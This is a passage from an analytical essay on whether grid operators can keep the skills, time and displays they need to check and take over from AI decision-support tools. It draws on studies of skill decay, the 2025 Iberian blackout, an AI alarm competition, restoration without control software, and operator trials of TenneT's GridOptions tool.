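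People in those studies lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact even when they seldom practised it, but they had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. Bainbridge's warning about diagnosis therefore seems more relevant to grids than her warning about manual control, since a grid operator needs little dexterity to send a switching command but has to know which one to send.

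Evidence from process control covers much shorter periods. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) describes an experiment in which 240 engineering students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant. The start-up had at least 13 steps, and students had three or four minutes to complete it. Two weeks after two hours of training, students who had received no refresher made more mistakes than those who had. The experiment doesn't show how quickly experienced operators lose skill, because the students were beginners and the refresher groups may have done better partly because they had learned more. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues write that little is known about what affects skill decay in highly automated workplaces.

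Bainbridge's claim that process knowledge develops *only* through use and feedback is harder to test. If "use" includes simulators, as her recommendations imply, a company could automate a task and still have operators practice it.

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that everyday practice prepares operators for hard cases. Everyday work did not prepare FirstEnergy's operators for a silent alarm failure in 2003, and it gives operators no practice at restoring a grid after a blackout, with or without AI. Losing routine practice would do the most harm in emergencies that resemble ordinary work, such as an overload for which the AI recommends the wrong remedy.

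### New dispatch software in California

The closest thing to a field test of this argument comes from California. Schulman and Roe's *High Reliability Management* is a long-term study of the people who run the state's high-voltage grid. Schulman, a political scientist, later described what happened when CAISO, the state's grid company, automated much of its dispatching, the task of telling power stations how much to produce.

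A program introduced in 2004 looked for the cheapest way to balance the grid every five minutes and was meant to reduce the need for operators' judgement. *Transitioning to Autonomy* (Schulman, 2015) reports that its early errors were obvious, such as a dispatch for 5 million megawatts, roughly a hundred times California's peak demand. Later errors were harder to detect, and operators could no longer follow the reasoning behind some dispatches.

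Operators worked around the program by altering the demand forecast it used. For example, an operator who thought it was dispatching too little could enter a higher forecast to get more generation. Software engineers then used these workarounds to tune the program. This worked only because the operators could tell when a dispatch looked wrong. Someone who had learned the job from the program's dispatches would have had less to compare them with.

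A later, larger system added a state estimator, about 3,000 pricing points and rules based on how operators had handled past problems. It responded faster, but people took longer to find the cause of a dispatching error. One operator said a one-megawatt difference could now matter a great deal, and this was "beyond the detectability of the operator". Others complained that the system took too much attention and left less spare capacity to help when something went wrong.

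Schulman's account consists of workshop slides with observations and operators' comments, but no error rates. It supports Bainbridge's conclusion better than it supports her explanation. The operators could no longer use their experience to predict how the grid would behave because the software had changed its behavior, not because they had lost their skills through disuse. This could happen within weeks of a company introducing a new tool, well before anyone's skills had time to decay.

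### What Nordic operators expect

Svensson and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden interviewed 16 people in the Nordic countries about the next round of automation. Eleven thought that more automation could turn operators into observers, and six worried about preserving skills and knowledge. Only three of the 16 worked for grid companies. Most of the others came from the nuclear industry, including many specialists who had never been operators.

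Svensson's thesis adds two interviews and a questionnaire that 15 operators at Nordic grid companies completed. Nine of the 15 were optimistic about more automated tools, and 12 expected such tools to make their work more efficient. Nine were dissatisfied with their current tools. One operator asked, "Will we keep the manual fallback procedures fresh, or will we forget". Another wrote that the operator's role was to take over when the systems failed, which would require more training for rare events.

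The reasons for wanting automation were practical. The Nordic electricity market is moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods, and one operator wrote that people could not repeat their current manual work every 15 minutes. That work may soon have to be automated, even if doing it by hand helped people maintain their skills.

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) also reports the concerns of 15 Nordic grid operators about reliability, stress and skill requirements. It appears to use the same questionnaire as the thesis, so the two should not count as separate confirmation. The operators were volunteers and may hold stronger views than their colleagues. Their answers show what they fear, but nobody tested whether their skills had changed.

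### Veterans, newcomers and retirees

A grid company can lose expertise in three ways, and each calls for a different response. One is that experienced staff may lose skills they no longer use. Frank and Kluge draw on a theory that unused knowledge stays in memory but becomes harder to retrieve. If that is right, a veteran who hesitates over a manual study may recover the skill after some practice.

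Newcomers have no earlier skill to recover. To illustrate with invented numbers, an operator who handles two overloads a shift for 180 shifts a year would handle 2,520 over seven years, about the time it takes to become an expert. If a tool solved 95% of them, the operator would work out only 126 alone, all of them cases the tool could not handle. A newcomer would have far fewer easy cases to learn from before meeting the hard ones.

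Newcomers may also miss the earlier stages of a career. Most nuclear operators in the Nordic countries start as technicians in the plant. Five of the people Svensson and colleagues interviewed discussed how future operators would gain their knowledge. One grid interviewee in the thesis said much training now happened during ordinary work, because people still made the decisions. If a computer made most of them, the company would have to provide that training some other way.

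Even without automation, when the only operator who remembers why a transformer overheats retires, the company loses that knowledge unless someone has recorded it or passed it on. Automation makes the knowledge harder to rebuild if the successor rarely works on that part of the grid. Fallon, Jefferson and Andersen (2022), in *An Analysis of Grid Operator Survey Responses*, surveyed 20 operators and found that inexperience was already among the most common problems on shift, along with high mental workload and fatigue. The survey does not show that retirement or automation caused the inexperience.

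None of these grid studies measured operators' skill before and after they started using an AI tool. The closest measured case is in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found that doctors at four Polish centres detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before they began using AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

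### What tools can record and teach

Some of operators' unwritten knowledge could easily be recorded. A company can give the hot transformer a lower limit in the software, or replace the slow plant's registered rate with its measured one. Every operator and tool can then use the correction, even after the person who noticed the problem retires. CAISO's engineers did something similar when they tuned their program using operators' workarounds. One interviewee in Svensson and colleagues' study wanted the industry to go further and put knowledge about each facility into digital tools and instructions, as oil and gas companies had done.

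Knowledge is hard to record when experts cannot explain how they reached a judgement. CAISO's later system contained rules drawn from operators' past responses, but Schulman notes that it did not capture their ability to respond in real time. Written knowledge also goes out of date. If the slow plant gets a new control system, somebody has to notice that the old correction is now wrong.

AI tools might teach newcomers as well as replace their practice. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom had an assistant that suggested replies. Less experienced agents improved most, and agents kept some of their improvement when the assistant was temporarily unavailable, which is good evidence that people can learn from a tool's advice. But support agents handle many similar conversations and soon find out whether an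 answer worked, while a grid operator may follow a poor switching plan for years without a failure that would expose it.

For grids, such assistants are mostly proposals. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes eGridGPT, a system under development at a US national laboratory that would combine generative AI with a digital twin, a computer model of the grid. An operator could in principle ask it why a remedy works and try another. It is not yet known whether novices would learn more that way than by solving the problem themselves.

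Automation may also change the skills operators need. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes pulp-mill workers who had judged the process by sight, touch and smell, then moved to control rooms where they had to reason from figures on screens. They lost direct contact with the material but could learn to understand the process in a new way. People hired after the change would not have the years of physical experience that helped these workers interpret the figures.

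In grid control rooms, the new skills include checking a program's input data and knowing how its algorithm works. One Nordic operator called them "bug fixing" and doubted that operators wanted to learn them. These skills would help an operator spot an outdated network file or a bad forecast, but would be less useful when the program lacks a limit it needs, because spotting that takes knowledge of the grid itself.

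## Taking over from the software in time

An operator who has spotted a bad recommendation for an overloaded line still has to find a different remedy, arrange it with other people and carry it out before equipment trips. Some problems leave plenty of time for this, but others are over before anyone could read the first alarm.

### How long a takeover takes

A takeover has five parts: noticing the problem, diagnosing it, choosing a remedy, coordinating it by telephone and executing it. Execution alone can use up most of the time. In the earlier example, shifting 25 megawatts between two power stations takes 25 of the operator's 30 minutes, even if the second station responds at its registered rate, leaving five minutes for the other four parts. Opening a busbar coupler by remote control takes only seconds, so the operator has nearly the full half hour to check the new layout.

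Checking also takes time. Contingency analysis typically runs every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), so the results on the screen may describe the grid as it was before the last switching action.

| Problem | Approximate time available | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a line | A fraction of a second | Protective relays |
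| Frequency falling after a large power station shuts down | Seconds | Automatic reserves, then automatic disconnection of customers |
| Overloaded line | Minutes | An operator with a remedy ready |
| N-1 rule broken, but nothing overloaded yet | 30 minutes | An operator, with time for a study and phone calls |
| Wrong forecast behind a day-ahead plan | Hours | An operator or the planning staff |

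An operator has time to correct a tool that recommends tomorrow's grid layout or a remedy for a possible overload. If AI controlled voltage or frequency directly and made a mistake, only other automatic equipment could respond in time, and only if engineers had designed it for that kind of fault.

The time operators have to take over depends partly on rules. *Parameters related to voltage issues* (2016), guidance from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, covers how long power stations must stay connected when the voltage is too high. The period has to be long enough for the grid company to bring the voltage down, so it should be longer where the remedies are manual. Spain relied heavily on manual remedies in April 2025.

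### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 that day, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The European expert panel that investigated the blackout traced it to a rapid rise in voltage and did not attribute it to AI. But the panel's timeline shows how little time operators may have to correct a fast-moving problem by hand.

The voltage depended on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage. A line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power but absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current, so lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Conventional power stations can adjust their absorption continuously, but Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive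 power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.

In the half hour before the blackout, operators were dealing with a different problem, two oscillations in the grid. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage in Iberia swung back and forth about every 1.6 seconds. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel traced this oscillation to power electronics in one area of southern Spain. A slower oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with Iberia swinging against eastern Europe about every five seconds.

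According to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), the operators reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines to strengthen the network, which spread the same power over more lines. They reduced exports to France by cutting solar output in the south, which lowered the load on the lines further. They also switched off some reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. All three steps made sense as responses to the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage. The Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica (2025), says that it managed the link with France under a procedure agreed with RTE, its French counterpart. The measures stopped the oscillations, and at 12:32 the voltage was still within limits.

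Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025), which draws on the Spanish government's report, says Red Eléctrica realised during that half hour that the network had become more vulnerable to oscillations. In recordings that EPRI reviewed, Red Eléctrica's operators discussed a shortage of generators able to control voltage in the south and cited the market's cost ranking as an obstacle to getting more. Gas-fired stations would have taken too long to start, and EPRI asks why nobody brought hydropower stations online instead.

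EPRI did this work for Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with a stake in who is blamed, and Endesa supplied the recordings. EPRI also wrote its analysis before the panel's final report came out. The recordings are good evidence that the operators had noticed the problem, but weaker evidence that they had a practical remedy and failed to use it.

The pace of switching made it harder to foresee side effects. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two voltage settings, an average of one action every 25 seconds. If an analysis program had run every five minutes, they would have taken about 12 actions between results. Public reports do not describe which analysis tools the Spanish control room had or what those tools showed.

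The collapse itself took less than a minute and a half:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise, and large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | A further 928 megawatts disconnects across several regions |
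| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips, and the system collapses |

Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. Even the first reduction of 500 megawatts could have removed about 100 megavars of absorption, if the plants were absorbing about 0.2 megavars per megawatt, the top of the range EPRI gives.

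Only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Operators had to connect the rest manually, so they could not do it in time. An operator who understood the danger when the voltage first rose would have had 57 seconds before the transformer tripped, and 27 more before the collapse.

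A live alarm with the fixed thresholds of Europe's incident classification scale would not have gone off for either the oscillations or the high voltage in Spain. Investigators use the scale after an incident, and a chapter of the final report, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), compares the events with it. The oscillations met none of its criteria. Voltage exceeded 110% of nominal for only 16 seconds, and the scale counts only violations that last more than 30.

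Automatic protection failed too. Both countries' emergency schemes disconnected customers as designed, but they were built to correct low frequency. Disconnecting customers reduced the load on the lines and removed more absorption of reactive power, so the voltage rose further. The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. EPRI reports that RTE already has automatic switching on about half of its comparable equipment. In 2022, during a seven-second fault in Sweden, 35 such devices switched in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse.

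People had a realistic chance to prevent the blackout only earlier, when they still had hours to act. One of two power stations chosen to support the voltage in the southwest became unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement, according to EPRI. Large voltage swings began at about 10:30 in the morning. An operator using an AI tool therefore needs to check a recommendation's side effects before accepting it. For example, if a tool proposed reconnecting ten lines to calm an oscillation, the operator would need to know how that would affect the voltage.

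### An agent that warns when it is unsure

Operators would have more time if software warned them before it failed. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), Marot, Donnot and colleagues from RTE and several partners proposed this for AI agents that choose grid actions. An agent would raise an alarm when it had little confidence in its own actions, so that the operator would know when to take over.

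They tested the idea in a competition, one of a series in which AI agents run a simulated grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a review of the previous edition, had named cooperation with people as the next research direction. In the new edition, agents ran part of a standard test network through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. Lines also disconnected automatically if they stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes. An agent failed the week if any customers lost supply.

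Each alarm had to name one of three areas of the grid. To discourage constant alarms, the researchers gave each agent an attention budget, a rough model of how much a human operator can attend to. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent could therefore raise three alarms in a row, but then had to wait about 16 hours for the next.

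The researchers considered 35 minutes the ideal warning, enough for an operator to study the problem and make an informed decision. Alarms counted only if they came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. In the published formula, a valid alarm t minutes before the failure scored 100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25), and naming the wrong area cut the score by a third. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200, and a week without failure scored 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

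The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of eight. In the winner's other three failures, its alarm came only ten minutes ahead, too late to count. The runner-up's alarm came too late three times and too early once, 75 minutes before the failure.

The agents were worse at locating the trouble. The published scores fit the published formula only if its fraction is squared. If that is the formula used, only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area. An operator who trusted the other eight would have started by studying the wrong part of the grid.

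Most alarms were also false, in that no failure followed. The winning agent raised about 0.63 alarms a day. At that rate, it would have raised about 70 in the 16 weeks it completed, compared with five valid warnings in the weeks it failed. Some of the 70 may have signaled real danger that the agent then avoided. No human operators took part, so the competition could not test whether people would keep responding to such alarms or could take over within 35 minutes.

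To study why good warnings are hard to produce, Marot and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. With an agent that took no action, the rule gave successful warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios. With a more capable agent, it succeeded in only 10, because that agent often solved the overloads that had set off the alarm. Simulating further line losses in advance raised the results to 21 for the inactive agent and 13 for the more capable one. As an agent improves, its remaining failures become harder to predict from simple signs.

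The researchers concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough and that future agents might have to learn when to warn. The runner-up had already combined fixed rules with a learned model. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also surveys later work, describes the winner's alarm as a separate module that responds when the agent cannot solve an overload. Agents of this kind are still at the research stage, so the evidence on their warnings comes from simulations.

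### When the agent is confidently wrong

The winning agent searched for a series of up to four actions, simulated the best candidates and raised an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. But if the simulation uses the wrong network model, the agent may find a remedy that works only in the simulation, and so raise no alarm.

The tool in the earlier example, which counted a disconnected line as in service, would fail in this way. The competition did not test such errors because every agent received the complete state of the simulated grid, whereas real control rooms rely on estimates and sometimes on outdated files.

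An operator who stepped in only after an alarm would have been too late for three of the winner's eight failures, even with perfectly accurate data. The results therefore don't yet support Marot and colleagues' hope that warnings would relieve operators of constant supervision.

A better safeguard is a check that does not depend on the agent's confidence. Suppose the agent predicts that a switching action will reduce the flow on line A to 70 megawatts, and the meter then shows 78. The difference suggests the model is wrong. This check comes only after the action, so it suits small steps that the operator can reverse. Before larger steps, the operator needs a separate contingency analysis that uses network data from a different source.

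### Restoring the grid without the EMS

In the worst case, operators lose all their software, including SCADA and the rest of the EMS. In 2017, staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) published a review of whether companies could restore the grid after a blackout without this software. Working with NERC and its regional bodies, they visited eight organisations, studied their restoration plans and interviewed their staff. All eight said they could carry out the plans, but more slowly.

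The reviewers questioned eight organisations but did not test them. They had chosen organisations they considered competent, including some with experience of major storms or blackouts. Most of the eight had never practised restoration without SCADA. Their answers are good evidence of what such a restoration would involve, but weaker evidence that an average company could do it.

The first steps in restoring power depend least on the control room's computers. Staff at power stations that can start without outside power control the startup themselves. They also keep the frequency steady in each island, a part of the grid that runs separately until operators join it to the others. Trained technicians at substations can connect two islands without SCADA. The state estimator and contingency analysis stop working, but operators don't need them at this stage because they can follow steps that engineers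 have already simulated.

Reconnecting customers takes much longer without SCADA because the operator has to phone the power station and the substation at each step to check that the island is stable. As islands merge, manual calculations become less practical and the missing analysis programs matter more. Some organisations said they might keep islands separate until SCADA returned, so that a new failure would black out a smaller area.

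If restoration is delayed, substation batteries could run out. They typically last at least eight hours, but the organisations expected a full restoration to take more than a day even with SCADA. FERC's reviewers therefore recommended longer-lasting backup power at the most important sites.

The control room would also need people for jobs that software normally does. Field staff would switch equipment and read meters. A "communicator" would organise their reports, and scribes would keep the log. "Pinners" would mark the state of each line on a paper diagram with coloured pins. Engineers would type the readings into a separate power-flow program to test the next step, and others would track each island's reserves in a spreadsheet. One suggestion was to keep a laminated copy of the spreadsheet in case the computers failed.

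Substation meters generally show amperes but control rooms work in megawatts, so the organisations' operators convert readings using tables based on the formula S = √3 × V × I. If line A ran at 110 kilovolts, a reading of 525 amperes would mean √3 × 110 × 0.525 = 100 megavolt-amperes. This equals 100 megawatts only if the line carries no reactive power.

Taking over from the software depends on voice communication. NATF, an association of North American transmission companies, presents the industry's own "spare tire" plan in *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017). It considered the loss of both main and backup systems across several regions for several days. In a limited survey, companies ranked 11 capabilities they would need. Voice communication with other organisations came first and internal voice communication second. State estimation and contingency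 analysis shared eighth place, and load and wind forecasting came last.

The low rank of forecasting suggests that grid companies could manage without their most developed use of AI during such an emergency. But wind and solar power have grown since 2017. During the Iberian restoration, solar and wind generation that operators could not control made some grid islands unstable, as Power Magazine reports, and several attempts to rebuild the grid from local power stations failed. Voice systems also failed at distribution companies and power stations, though not at transmission companies. The expert panel recommended at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not rely on public networks.

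### Whether the crew is large enough

The people on shift could not do this work alone. SCADA collects readings from substations every few seconds. Suppose a company has to monitor 60 substations by phone instead, calling each one for a reading every 15 minutes, and each call takes two minutes. The calls would add up to 480 minutes every hour, enough to occupy eight people who do nothing else. Staffing each substation with one person around the clock, in 12-hour shifts, would take another 120 people.

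The organisations in FERC's review said they had enough staff, but they were counting people from across the company, including those who normally maintain or build lines. They would not staff every substation, and they would move skilled people on once the switching was done. NATF is more cautious, pointing out that the people who would run the grid by hand would also have to repair it, and that they could not keep this up indefinitely.

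A company that cuts staff because AI has taken over routine work may lose some of this reserve without noticing. The control room might look fully staffed while fewer people elsewhere in the company can read a substation meter or run a power-flow study. Neither review covers this, since both predate current AI tools.

Losing only the AI tools is a smaller emergency, but it could still overwhelm a crew. Suppose a manual balancing check takes 20 minutes for each trading period. With hourly periods, one operator can do the check and have 40 minutes left. With 15-minute periods, like those the Nordic market is introducing, the checks would take 80 minutes of work every hour, so even an operator with perfect manual skills would fall behind.

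A fallback plan therefore has to reduce the work as well as find people to do it. NATF distinguishes between doing many operations by hand and doing only selected ones, which a company can sustain for longer. A grid company that loses its AI tools could cancel planned outages, keep the grid in a familiar layout and hold more generation in reserve. This would cost more than running the grid close to its limits, but operators would have fewer decisions to make and more time for each.

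## Displays that let operators check the AI

An operator with only five minutes can't repeat a tool's calculations, so any check has to be quick. The evidence must come from a source other than the AI, be visible without extra work, and use terms the operator already knows. FirstEnergy's operators checked callers' reports against the same alarm system that had failed. At Texas City, the inflow and outflow readings were on different screens. The engineer who tried ACAT had to translate its numbers into substation names before he could judge its advice.

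Checks that take extra work soon become a burden. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. These are preferences from design workshops, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

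Operators need a figure from an independent source to check an AI's forecast, and this can be hard to arrange. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, argue for one unified interface, partly because new equipment has overloaded operators with unnecessary alarms and data. Such an interface would save a lot of searching. But if the AI's forecast and the figure beside it come from the same file, their agreement doesn't show that the forecast is right, and a unified display can hide the shared source. The display should therefore show the source and time of each figure.

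### Showing what the automation is doing

One approach is to increase automation transparency, the degree to which a display shows what the software is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in full-scope simulators, which are replicas of a control room driven by a model of the whole plant.

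In two of the experiments, crews benefited from displays that showed the activity of small automatic functions acting on individual components. These functions included controllers, protections and interlocks (which block unsafe actions). In the other experiment, software carried out whole procedures, and crews showed no such benefit from dedicated displays of its activity.

One possible reason is that operators have more to understand when software works through a procedure. A symbol beside a pump is enough to show that an interlock is keeping it from starting, but the software has a plan, a current step and reasons for the next one. Its separate displays may also have contributed, since operators had to look away from the plant to read them. The experiments can't separate these two explanations.

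An AI agent that loads a network file, runs a contingency analysis and summarises the result resembles the procedure software much more than an interlock. A log of its steps is useful to investigators afterwards, but the nuclear experiments give little reason to think it would help an operator catch a mistake during a shift.

Results from other fields are mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally positive trend for transparency. Transparency looked promising when people responded to proposals from software or supervised the software, and it did not seem to add to their workload. More than half the experiments were military, one was nuclear and none concerned power grids.

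In her 2023 University of Toronto thesis, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies statistically and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. In her own experiment, 24 people used a machine-learning tool for planning maintenance. She found no evidence that showing them the reasons for its output made them rely on it more appropriately or work more effectively. The two reviews could both be right if some designs help and others don't, but then a grid company can't assume that its own design will help.

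What a display explains may matter more than how much it explains. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between simulated ships. People who learned beforehand which factors the aid considered followed its advice more and performed better. Confidence estimates beside each recommendation brought no benefit. A grid tool could easily display a permanent note such as "checks line loading, does not check voltage". However, people in the experiment improved by following the aid more often, whereas operators who catch an error have to reject the AI's advice.

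Hiding the automation can be far worse. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. The sensors were wrong, and the pilots were fighting a system that their manual did not mention. But the researchers do not recommend showing everything. They cite electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects skids and saves thousands of lives, and a 2009 experiment in Halden's laboratory in which information about the automation overloaded operators.

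They also doubt that operators will fully understand the most complex AI. They suggest that a more realistic aim may be a simplified rationale that operators can use to justify relying on an otherwise opaque system. This is a weak safeguard against errors, because a simplified rationale can sound just as convincing when the recommendation is wrong.

### Showing the limits of the process

Another approach is to show the process so clearly that operators can recognize bad advice. Ecological interface design does this by drawing the physical limits and relations that govern a process. A conventional diagram shows pumps, pipes and valves with a number beside each, and an ecological display might add the balance between inflow and outflow. At Texas City, a bar showing the accumulated difference would have grown for three hours while the level reading fell.

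In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested such displays in a simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant with six licensed crews from the real plant. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results come from six turbine operators, one from each crew.

They worked with three sets of displays: computer versions of the plant's old wall panels, an improved set with small trend charts and some added graphics, and the ecological set. The alarms looked the same in all three. Plant procedures covered the faults in three of the six scenarios. A process expert scored performance against a list of desirable actions, with up to three points for each action, and the researchers analysed the periods before and after the first alarm separately.

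The ecological displays helped operators markedly when they were monitoring for a fault that no procedure covered, before any alarm had sounded. They made no difference to the other tasks. The benefit before the alarms is encouraging for grids, because FirstEnergy's operators also had no alarm and no rule that they knew applied. The researchers had expected the displays to help throughout the unfamiliar scenarios, but the benefit disappeared once the alarms began. With only six operators, a moderate benefit after that point could easily have gone undetected.

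An earlier test by Jamieson, with professional operators in a petrochemical simulator, agreed with many of the laboratory findings on ecological displays. In the nuclear experiment, operators had to find faults in the plant, and no AI gave them wrong advice. Using these displays to check an AI is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from the evidence.

### One overloaded line on the screen

An ecological display for the invented line A could be a horizontal bar with a fixed mark at the line's 100-megawatt limit. A solid section shows the metered flow of 80 megawatts, and a lighter section shows the extra load line A would carry if line B failed. Two markers show where the bar would end after the recommended remedy. The AI calculates one, and a separate contingency analysis calculates the other using switch positions from live SCADA data.

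If the AI's network model still included the disconnected third line from the earlier example, the AI's marker would be on the limit and the other program's marker would be 18 megawatts past it. The operator could see that the two programs disagree without knowing which is right, and a zero reading on the third line's meter would show where to look for the cause.

A few more items would expose other errors from the earlier examples:

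| On the display | Source | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Solar output so far today, against the forecast | Meters | A plan that assumed too little sunshine |
| Minutes the remedy needs, against the 30 allowed | The power station's past response times | A remedy that is too slow |
| Number of lines supplying each town after the switching | Live switch positions and the proposed changes | A layout that leaves a town on a single line |
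| Total flow into each substation, against total flow out | Meters | A faulty meter |

The second row would put some of the operators' unwritten knowledge on the screen, such as how slowly one power station responds on cold mornings.

This display is only a sketch, and it would be harder to build for a whole grid. An operator can't watch hundreds of bars, so software would have to choose which to show. If the AI chose, the operator would again not see what the AI had missed. Using the separate analysis to rank the lines avoids this, unless both programs use the same faulty state estimate, so the meter readings have to stay visible too.

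### Ways of presenting advice

The time available limits how a tool can usefully present its advice. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a "last time to decide", the deadline minus the time the action takes. If operators have 30 minutes to correct line A, they must decide by minute 5 to shift output between power stations, but can wait until almost minute 30 to use a busbar coupler.

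A single recommendation is the quickest display to read. In the formaldehyde experiment, people whose AI suggested one response at a time reacted faster but scored lower on questions about the state of the plant. This display suits an operator who is a few minutes into an emergency better than one doing an evening study.

Choosing among several ranked options takes longer because the operator has to compare them. In Idaho National Laboratory's experiment, students who chose from proposals handled faults about as well as those who worked by hand, which is modest evidence for offering options. But the options can be less independent than they look. If 20 strategies all rest on the same forecast, one forecasting error can spoil all 20. Ranking also makes it easy for a busy operator to take the top option without comparing it with the others, so the list works like a single recommendation.

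In a critique, the operator makes a plan and the AI looks for problems in it. Mussi and colleagues describe a possible use in railways, where an assistant could validate a dispatcher's own changes to the timetable, but they do not present it as tested. Operators would keep practising the whole task, but they would need the full time to plan by hand, plus time for the check. The AI can also miss a problem, and an operator who accepts the plan because the AI flagged nothing makes an error of omission.

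A what-if simulation lets the operator try a remedy before using it. According to Mussi and colleagues, grid engineers already explore solutions by hand and verify them with simulations. The evidence for this method therefore comes more from long use than from controlled comparison. Each alternative requires another run. If running the simulation and reading the results took three minutes, an operator could test one remedy by minute 5, or nine by minute 27. Like any second check, the simulation needs its own network data.

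Finally, the software can withhold its advice until the operator has decided. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 people swapped ingredients in meals with an AI's help. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Grid operators might react differently, but deciding first takes as long as working without the AI. Operators have time for that in a day-ahead study but rarely in an emergency.

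### What TenneT's operators made of GridOptions

GridOptions presents several strategies, with evidence for and against each. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested it with all eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, 2025). Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI. Three of them then worked freely on larger tasks while the researchers recorded what they did. Two of the three had done excellently in the first round, and the third less well.

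| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the small tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust and acceptance | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Similarity between operators' ways of working | 99.3 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. The operators were not very familiar with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they were positive about the tools' potential.

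These are good results for usability, and few studies include every user of a working tool. The workload score of exactly zero suggests that the tasks were easy, since even a good tool should take some effort on a difficult evening. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for TenneT, which developed the tool. More importantly, the test did not include any poor advice from the AI, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not show that operators can catch GridOptions' errors.

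The recordings do show where a check might fail. Operators normally looked at the overview, then the loading of individual lines, then the strategies, and finally a drawing of the exact switching actions. Some skipped the drawing because they already knew the actions. Skipping it usually saves time, but operators could miss a change if an update altered the switching behind a familiar strategy.

### Letting the operator steer the search

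GridOptions sends information only from the software to the operator. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) explores how the two could work together more closely. The researchers held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which senior and regional operators described their reasoning aloud, but they don't report how many operators took part.

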